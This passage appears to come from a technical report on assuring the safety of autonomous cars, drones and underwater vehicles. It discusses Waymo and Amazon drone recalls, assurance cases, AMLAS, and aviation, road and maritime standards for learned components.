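This suggests that driverless cars in general rarely run into the car ahead. But a car that brakes abruptly for no reason would also have a low ratio, because other drivers would hit it more often. Jang found no sign of such braking in how often the cars were stationary at impact, but this is only indirect evidence. The mix of crash types also doesn't show whether a company's cars crash more often than human drivers do, since doubling every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged.

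Uber and Cruise each lost their driverless programme after a single accident. Teoh and colleagues describe how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and how a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Explaining accidents like these requires tracing what the car detected, what action it selected and what happened next. Crash rates averaged over millions of miles do not contain these details.

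### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but then drove past the bus while children could still have been crossing. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear it, although the bus had not moved. The rule had not caused this problem before the release.

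The car had already stopped for the school bus, so more training images of school buses would not have corrected this error. The requirement to stay stopped conflicted with the requirement to keep out of the way, and the software wrongly gave priority to the second. Waymo did not specify whether the changed prediction method was a neural network. Either way, a test of the predictions alone could have missed the fault, because it appeared only when they interacted with an older rule. A closed-loop test with a stationary bus would have been much more likely to find it.

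The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 violations by January, some after the recall. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, the new predictions cannot fully explain the violations.

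A case in Austin on 12 January 2026 involved Waymo's remote assistance, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

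The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the car had correctly stopped before a wrong answer from its human assistant led it to drive on. A designer could require the car to stay stopped as long as its own sensors detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. Cars would then sometimes wait unnecessarily.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed its remedy.

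### Floods and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. The car had perceived the hazard but responded to it wrongly.

Waymo did not have a complete repair at the time of the recall. On the day of the incident, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from higher-speed roads that were likely to flood. These changes limited where and when the cars could drive but did not change their ability to handle floods. The precaution was sensible if Waymo can predict which roads will flood.

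Perception played a part in a series of freeway incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. They had failed to recognise the roadworks, prioritised avoiding another hazard, or both.

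Waymo updated the software and returned to the freeways on 25 June. By November, its cars had entered active construction zones so often that California banned them from freeways. The Straits Times reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States and filed another recall, for which it was still working on a remedy. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries caused by its cars entering closed lanes.

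Fixing the known cases did not solve the general problem, as with TaxiNet at the runway intersection. Planned closures can go on a map in advance, but workers can move cones at any time, and the possible layouts are practically unlimited. Testing the signs and cones that caused the last incident may therefore provide little evidence about the next arrangement.

### Two delivery drones that stopped their motors

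Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has six propellers. On 16 December 2024, an MK30 dropped a package at a test site in Oregon, climbed to 217 feet (66 m), cut power to all its propellers and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same from 183 feet (56 m), DroneXL (2025) reports.

Amazon MK30 drones crashed in Oregon after their systems wrongly registered that they were on the ground. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* summarises the NTSB's findings, which Bloomberg first reported. The lidar sensors that measure the drones' height gave false readings. Rain and a software change that had increased the sensors' sensitivity made the readings worse. Earlier models had "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirm a landing, but Amazon removed them from the MK30.

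Nothing in the findings suggests that a neural network was at fault. A sensor failed in rain, the software accepted its reading, and the design no longer included an independent check. Cutting the motors is correct once a drone has landed, but in flight it makes the drone fall. A fall from 66 m takes about four seconds, so there was hardly any time to correct the mistake.

Both drones had the same software and flew in the same rain, so the two flights were not independent trials. If they had been independent, with a one in 10,000 chance of such a failure on each flight, the chance of two failures in a row would have been one in 100 million.

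Amazon changed how its drones measure altitude, and the Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes in March 2025. In Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a spokesperson said the drones now use several sensor inputs, so one false lidar reading can no longer cause an accident. The company declined to describe how this works. If the other inputs also come from optical sensors, rain could affect them at the same time as the lidar.

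### Vehicles lost under the ice

Underwater vehicles have no operating record like Waymo's. Missions are few, and the best-known losses happened under Antarctic ice, where the British research vehicle Autosub2 disappeared in 2005 and the Swedish vehicle Ran in 2024. When a vehicle is lost under ice, its sensor logs are lost too, so investigators may never learn which part failed.

These losses indicate roughly how dangerous the environment is, but they are not evidence about neural networks. There may be no comparable public record for underwater vehicles with learned controllers. A team planning to send one under the ice therefore has to estimate the risk from a few missions and expert judgement.

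Suppose a vehicle has completed 20 missions in open water without being lost. The exact version of the 3/*n* bound then rules out only loss rates above 14 per cent per mission, and only for open water. The vehicle's log may also record four faults, such as a leak or a navigation error, that did no harm because the vehicle could surface. The team asks experts how likely each fault would have been to cause a loss under ice.

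If the experts answer 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the chance that the vehicle would have survived all four is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.65

Spread evenly over 20 missions, this is a risk of about 2.1 per cent per mission. If the experts doubled all their estimates, the risk would be 4.6 per cent. The team can use these figures to decide whether a mission is worth the possible loss of the vehicle, or which fault to repair first.

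The method uses faults that a simple count of losses would ignore, but its accuracy depends on the experts' judgement. Experts who have seen many leaks can judge what a leak would do under ice, but they have much less experience with learned controllers. A network that gives a slightly wrong command may also leave no fault in the log for them to judge.

### What the records leave out

Near misses rarely enter the public record. American companies have to report crashes, but passing a school bus without touching anyone does not count as a crash, so the bus violations do not appear in Waymo's crash statistics. The violations became known largely because the buses in Austin carried cameras. The federal investigation began after media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A similar fault around ambulances or parked delivery vans, which have no cameras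 to record passing cars, could continue for much longer unless the operator found and disclosed it.

Official investigators also leave out minor events. When an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, the Federal Aviation Administration looked into it, but the NTSB decided not to investigate, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The NTSB cannot investigate every damaged cable, but a cable strike that harms nobody can have the same cause as one that brings a drone down on a person.

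In June 2025, NHTSA raised the level of damage at which companies must report a crash, so a fall in reported crashes after that date may not mean that the cars drive better. The new threshold makes comparison with human drivers easier, but it leaves many small collisions out of the records that might have given early warning of a fault.

A long record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo acknowledges this and says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a firm result. The release that caused the school-bus problem was in wide use for about two months, or about 18 million miles if the fleet drove two million miles a week. Even with no serious-injury crashes, those miles would rule out only rates above 0.17 per million miles, slightly below the human benchmark of 0.21, and would give no useful information about deaths.

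Operators also choose where and when their vehicles drive. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's own comparison excludes freeways, where its cars had considerable trouble with roadworks, and the cities it covers have hardly any snow. Its benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day, because the human mileage data do not include it.

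Keeping cars away from roads that may flood helps make Waymo's service safe, but it also means the company stops collecting evidence on how the cars would behave there. Its 271 million miles of driving are strong evidence about safety on similar streets in similar weather, but weak evidence about safety in a city with icy roads.

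## How the evidence is combined for approval

Before a driverless car starts work in a city with icy roads, someone has to decide whether simulations, test drives and the record from warmer cities together show that it is safe enough. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for such a decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) notes that such cases have already helped to satisfy regulators where detailed rules did not exist, for instance for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight.

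### The case for an inspection drone

A made-up drone inspects concrete bridges. A perception network estimates its distance from the bridge with a camera, a small network controls the motors, and a monitor with a laser rangefinder brakes if the drone gets too close. The team claims that in daylight, in winds up to 10 m/s, the drone will hit the bridge at most once in 10,000 flight hours. It supports this claim with five smaller ones:

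| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Wind at the bridge stays below 10 m/s during flights | Readings from a mast on the bridge | The mast misses gusts around the piers |
| The controller keeps the drone within 1 m of its path in that wind | Closed-loop proof, compared with test flights | Real gusts may be sharper than the modelled ones |
| The drone needs rescuing at most once in 100 hours | 300 hours of inspections without a rescue | All the flights took place in one summer |
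| The monitor fails in at most one rescue in 100 | 300 staged rescues without a failure | Real emergencies may be harder |
| The network and the monitor fail independently | They use different sensors | Rain can affect both |

The team gets the third and fourth sub-claims by applying the 3/*n* bound to its test results. Multiplying the two rates gives one collision per 10,000 hours. But each result has 95 per cent confidence, so the team can only claim at least 90 per cent confidence in both. With ten such results, it could only claim at least 50 per cent.

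The doubt about rain is the most serious. Two Amazon delivery drones fell after their lidar sensors gave false readings in rain. If rain blinds both the camera and the laser once in 1,000 hours, the bridge drone will have ten times as many collisions as the team claims, even if the other four sub-claims are true. The team can add a sensor that works in rain or restrict the claim to dry weather. The restriction is cheaper, but it needs a new sub-claim that the operator will notice rain and land in time. The team has no evidence for that yet.

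### The six stages of AMLAS

The bridge drone's case includes little about how the team trained the perception network. In 2021 the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a free method for building that part of a case. AMLAS has six stages, and each must produce part of the argument and the evidence for it.

| Stage | What the team must produce | For the bridge drone |
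|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's role, its surroundings and the safety requirements it must help to meet | The network must measure distance well enough for the drone to stay clear |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, with reasons for them | It must not overestimate the distance by more than 1.2 m |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the data, separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification, and a record of how the team collected them | Pictures of wet and dry concrete, near and far, at all hours of daylight |
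| 4. Learning | The trained network, a log of design choices and internal test results | The reasons for choosing this network over others |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers have not used, with any proofs | Errors by distance, light and type of surface |
| 6. Deployment | Results from the network running in the vehicle, and a plan for handling its errors | Flights beside a real bridge |

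In stage 2, the team turns a requirement on the vehicle into a requirement on the network. Suppose the drone flies 3 m from the bridge at up to 2 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², it needs 0.8 m to stop. If gusts can push it 1 m off its path, 1.2 m is left for errors in the distance estimate. If the team forgot the reaction time, it would get 1.6 m and verify the network against that wrong limit in the later stages.

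Stage 3 requires the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. These requirements can conflict. For example, adding old photographs to fill a gap may make the data more complete but less relevant if the photographs were taken with a different camera.

For stage 5, York has published guidance on proofs. *Verification of the learned model*, by Grese and Pasareanu, describes how to prove robustness over larger regions than the usual small ones around single inputs. A program groups training examples that have the same label, and a verifier then proves how far from the centre of each group the network's answer stays the same. While the network is in use, a monitor can check whether a new input falls inside one of these regions. The proof shows only that the answer is constant, so if a group is wrongly labelled, the network can be proven to give the same wrong answer throughout that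 region.

AMLAS sets no pass mark, so a team can complete all six stages honestly and end up with a well-documented network that is not good enough. York wrote it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they go into service. It is less suited to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, because they create their own data as they learn, which leaves no fixed dataset to examine in stage 3.

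### Confidence that changes during a mission

A written assurance case can go out of date while the vehicle is moving, for example when clouds arrive. In a dynamic assurance case, some of the contents are updated during operation. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) proposes that people revise the written argument between missions and a computer recalculates a measure of confidence during each mission.

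They built such a measure for an unmanned aircraft that taxis using a wing-mounted camera, much as TaxiNet does. The claim is that the nose wheel is within 2 m of the centreline. A statistical model divides the runway's width into nine ranges and calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each. It uses the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier, the perception network's estimate, the current image and whether a detector has flagged that image as unusual. The confidence in the claim is the total probability of the seven ranges within 2 m.

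The model also predicts about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m limit. In one simulated run, it estimated a probability of about 95 per cent that the aircraft was within the limit. If the estimated probability of being outside is 30 per cent or more, the claim no longer holds and the aircraft can slow down or stop.

The model was validated only in simulation, where it was often better than the perception network at detecting when the aircraft had crossed the limit. Under an overcast sky at 12:15, one version of the network detected 1 per cent of violations and the model detected 99 per cent, but the model also raised false alarms in 20 per cent of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit. In clear weather at 11:45, the network detected 20 per cent of violations and the model 80 per cent. In three morning tests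 with another version of the network, the model made no errors. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that this validation was not exhaustive.

These results test the decision to stop but not the confidence figure, because a model that output 75 per cent wherever this one outputs 95 would have led to the same decisions. To check the figure, the team would have to collect many separate moments when the model output 95 per cent and see whether the aircraft was within 2 m in 19 out of 20.

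The figure may also be misleading when the model has no useful information. Asaadi and colleagues designed part of the model to spread the probability evenly when its inputs are unlike the data used to build it. An even spread over nine ranges puts 7/9 of the probability, or 78 per cent, within the limit and 22 per cent outside. Since 22 per cent is below the threshold of 30 per cent, this result would let the aircraft carry on. Other parts of the system might still slow it down, but a lower threshold would be safer.

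Asaadi and colleagues set the threshold at 30 per cent using the judgement of their industrial partners, who wanted to avoid both leaving the runway and stopping too often. If the probabilities were accurate, that threshold would be the best choice only if missing a violation were about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as an unnecessary stop, and nobody showed that it is.

Earlier methods calculated confidence from the structure of the argument, and Asaadi and colleagues criticise them for relying on subjective data. Their own method is an improvement because engineers can compare its output with the aircraft's actual position. Until someone has done that on a real runway, the confidence value is most useful as an additional warning signal, and the model that produces it needs its own assurance case.

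### Aviation: learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done the most to adapt aircraft certification to neural networks, through an approach called learning assurance. The agency reasons that checks should move from the code to the data and the training, and that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on data the network has not seen (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021).

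EASA worked out the steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a W, with an extra down and up for data and training:

1. Write the requirements for the system and the learned component.
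2. Collect, label and process the data.
3. Choose the types of network to try and how to measure their performance.
4. Train the networks and select one.
5. Test the selected network on data held back for this purpose.
6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Check the converted network's speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. Have the data and the training independently checked against the requirements.
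9. Verify the requirements for the whole system.

Testing many networks on the same data can easily undermine step 5. A network that is wrong on 1 per cent of images has a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 test images all right, which is the risk allowed for in the 3/*n* bound. If a team tries 20 equally poor networks whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 63 per cent. Networks trained on the same data tend to make similar errors, so the real chance is lower, but the team can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

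Step 7 is necessary because the aircraft's computer may store the weights less precisely than the computer used for training. Cima and colleagues therefore want evidence that the guarantees still hold after the weights are converted.

In step 8, the reviewers check whether the data are complete and representative. Data are complete if they include every relevant condition in the operating envelope, and representative if each condition appears about as often as in use. Suppose one flight minute in 1,000 has strong wind at sunset. A representative set of 10,000 minutes has only about ten such minutes, probably too few to train on. The team can add more for training, but it then needs a separate representative set to estimate the failure rate in service. EASA sets the objective and leaves the method to the applicant. MLEAP, a two-year EU-funded research project managed by EASA, looked for practical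 ways to check completeness and representativeness.

The W-shaped process is advice, but EASA published its first proposal for rules on AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2) and AI that works with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers only the first two. A bridge drone could count as Level 2 if a pilot is watching, but would fall outside the proposal if it flew unattended.

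Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal, expected in 2026 according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), is to apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also issued draft guidance on Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

### The joint standard and its ceiling

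Rules usually leave technical detail to industry standards. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for learned components (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

According to a presentation of the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning, and the network must stay fixed once it is in service. It also applies only up to assurance level C, where a failure would reduce safety margins or perhaps cause injuries but would not normally destroy the aircraft.

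Networks can still be used in some critical functions despite that ceiling, because existing guidance for aircraft systems lets designers split a function between independent parts. Even if losing the whole function would be catastrophic, one part can meet level A while another meets only level C. A network could therefore steer at level C if an independent monitor and backup controller met level A. Designers would then need strong evidence that the network would not fail at the same time as the monitor or backup controller.

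The restriction to supervised learning is a bigger obstacle for small drones, because many of the best learned flight controllers come from reinforcement learning. RAPTOR is a borderline case. Its student network learned by copying its teachers, which resembles supervised learning, but the teachers were trained with reinforcement learning. An applicant would have to explain why the teachers' commands were the right ones to copy.

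The draft has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December. A report on what reinforcement learning would need is due in mid-2027.

The United States has no equivalent of EASA's rule proposal. In 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a non-binding roadmap for AI safety. The roadmap distinguishes networks that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, and favours small steps and industry standards.

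If the FAA later accepts ARP6983, manufacturers will probably still be free to propose another way to comply. In November 2026, the FAA accepted an updated industry standard as a way to comply with 65 sections of its rules for small aeroplanes, but described conformity as "voluntary only" in its notice, quoted in AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*.

### Roads: hazards without a fault

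ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a car braking because of radar echoes from a manhole cover, or the Waymo car that detected floodwater and drove into it.

ISO 21448 calls something like the manhole cover a triggering condition. The team looks for such conditions, estimates the harm they could cause, and improves the function or restricts its use. It then tests the known conditions and searches for others, to shrink the "unknown unsafe" group that Rueß and Burton describe. The team also has to say how much remaining risk is acceptable.

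ISO 21448 applies to any driving function that relies on complex sensing, whether or not it contains a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for learned components. It covers safety requirements for the network, datasets from collection to maintenance, analysis of the network's errors, and monitoring after release. It also calls for an argument that combines this evidence.

UL 4600 centres the process on a required safety case, an argument that covers the whole autonomous vehicle, including maintenance and the people around it. The standard lists hundreds of topics that the case must address or justify leaving out, but it does not require a set number of test miles. Asaadi and colleagues cite it as a sign of growing agreement that autonomous systems need safety cases.

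UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the case is still true. For the claim "the car stays stopped for a school bus", an indicator could count how often a car drives on too early. The first such event would be evidence against the claim even if nobody was hurt, so the indicator would give a much earlier warning than crash statistics.

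### Sea: rules for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous ships. The code is for cargo ships covered by the main convention on safety at sea, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. It does not cover a 26 kg underwater vehicle.

Classification societies are private bodies that inspect ships against their own technical rules, and insurers and governments rely on their findings. One society, Bureau Veritas (2025), has published guidance on machine-learning systems that covers data, development, trustworthiness and examples of risk assessment. Societies also have rules for unmanned submersibles, which cover matters such as the pressure hull and power supply. An owner can ask a society to class a vehicle, but small survey and research vehicles can usually operate without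 classification.

In practice, the owner, the insurer and the captain of the launching ship often decide whether to send out a small underwater vehicle. This arrangement is less worrying than it would be for a car, since the vehicle carries nobody and is usually far from people. It is more of a concern when the vehicle operates near divers, pipelines or other vessels.

### Which documents bind, and what authorities have approved

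| Document | Status in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's rule proposal | Comments closed, final text pending | Not yet |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | No, but authorities may accept it as a way to comply |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | No |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 as a preliminary specification | No |
| UL 4600 | Published in 2020 and revised since | No |
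| IMO code | Timetable: voluntary version in May 2026, mandatory version in force in 2032 | No |
| Bureau Veritas guidance | Published in October 2025 | No |

Even a voluntary standard can have legal consequences. Carmakers write ISO standards into contracts with suppliers, and a company that ignored ISO 21448 would find that hard to defend in court after an accident.

No authority appears to have certified a neural network to fly or steer a civil aircraft under the ordinary software rules at any level. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says AI in commercial aviation is still limited to supporting decisions. Daedalean's system for spotting other aircraft was among the closest to approval, but it was not yet certified when Cima and colleagues described it as "on a path to certification".

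Drones can get permission to fly through routes that involve less scrutiny of the software. For many European operations, the operator assesses the risk to people on the ground and in the air, and a low-risk flight needs little evidence about the drone's design. The bridge drone could qualify as low-risk if the team closed the site. In 2022, the FAA certified Matternet's M2 delivery drone based largely on flight tests of the whole aircraft. In such approvals, the authority accepts the operation or the aircraft without certifying any network on board to an assurance level.

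Cars have a clearer precedent. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping is binding in countries that apply it, and it requires the manufacturer to explain its safety concept to the approval authority. In December 2021, Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The system uses cameras, and carmakers normally use neural networks to interpret camera images. The approval covered the whole system, with a driver ready to take over, and did not assign a separate level to the perception software.

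### Checklist or argument

Engineers have long disagreed about whether a regulator should prescribe the development work or let applicants argue that their own approach is safe. DO-178C is close to prescription, since it lists objectives for each software level and an auditor can check whether the developer met them. Prescriptive rules apply equally to all applicants and incorporate lessons from past accidents. They also suit systems whose failure rates are too low to measure, because the regulator can require careful development instead of an impractical billion hours of testing.

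A prescribed list of work suits neural networks poorly because nobody yet knows which work makes them safe. A network can pass every structural coverage test in one run, so requiring those tests would add cost and little safety. Compliance can also hide a bad assumption. Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in two crashes, had passed certification with a function that pushed the nose down on the reading of a single sensor. The safety assessment relied on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly.

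A team that writes an argued case at least has to state such assumptions, and the case can suit a design that no rule-writer foresaw. Critics answer that a team can write the case after it has decided to go ahead. The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson has objected that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. She wants them to look for ways it is unsafe.

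The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger, and about 40 per cent of the hazards listed in the case were still open. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and had treated the case as paperwork.

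Supporters of assurance cases reply that independent reviewers should challenge the argument, and UL 4600 requires independent assessment. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had approved work without properly checking it. A reviewer therefore needs the raw data, enough time and expertise to find mistakes, and the power to stop the approval. EASA lists expertise, audit access and test evidence among the things an authority should settle before it judges an AI system.

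The two approaches also overlap. UL 4600 combines an argument with a long checklist, and the draft ARP6983 sets stricter objectives where a failure could do more harm. For learned components, an argued case with a required minimum of tests seems the better choice for now, because a fixed list would probably be wrong and an argument without set requirements is too easy to adjust to reach the desired conclusion. The team should also write down its claims, and the results that would refute them, before testing begins.

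For the bridge drone, a useful reviewer would choose some of the 300 staged rescues without warning the team, and spray water on the camera and the laser at the same time. If the monitor then failed to brake, the team would have to change the drone or narrow the claim. A reviewer who only read the team's report of 300 successes would miss this failure.
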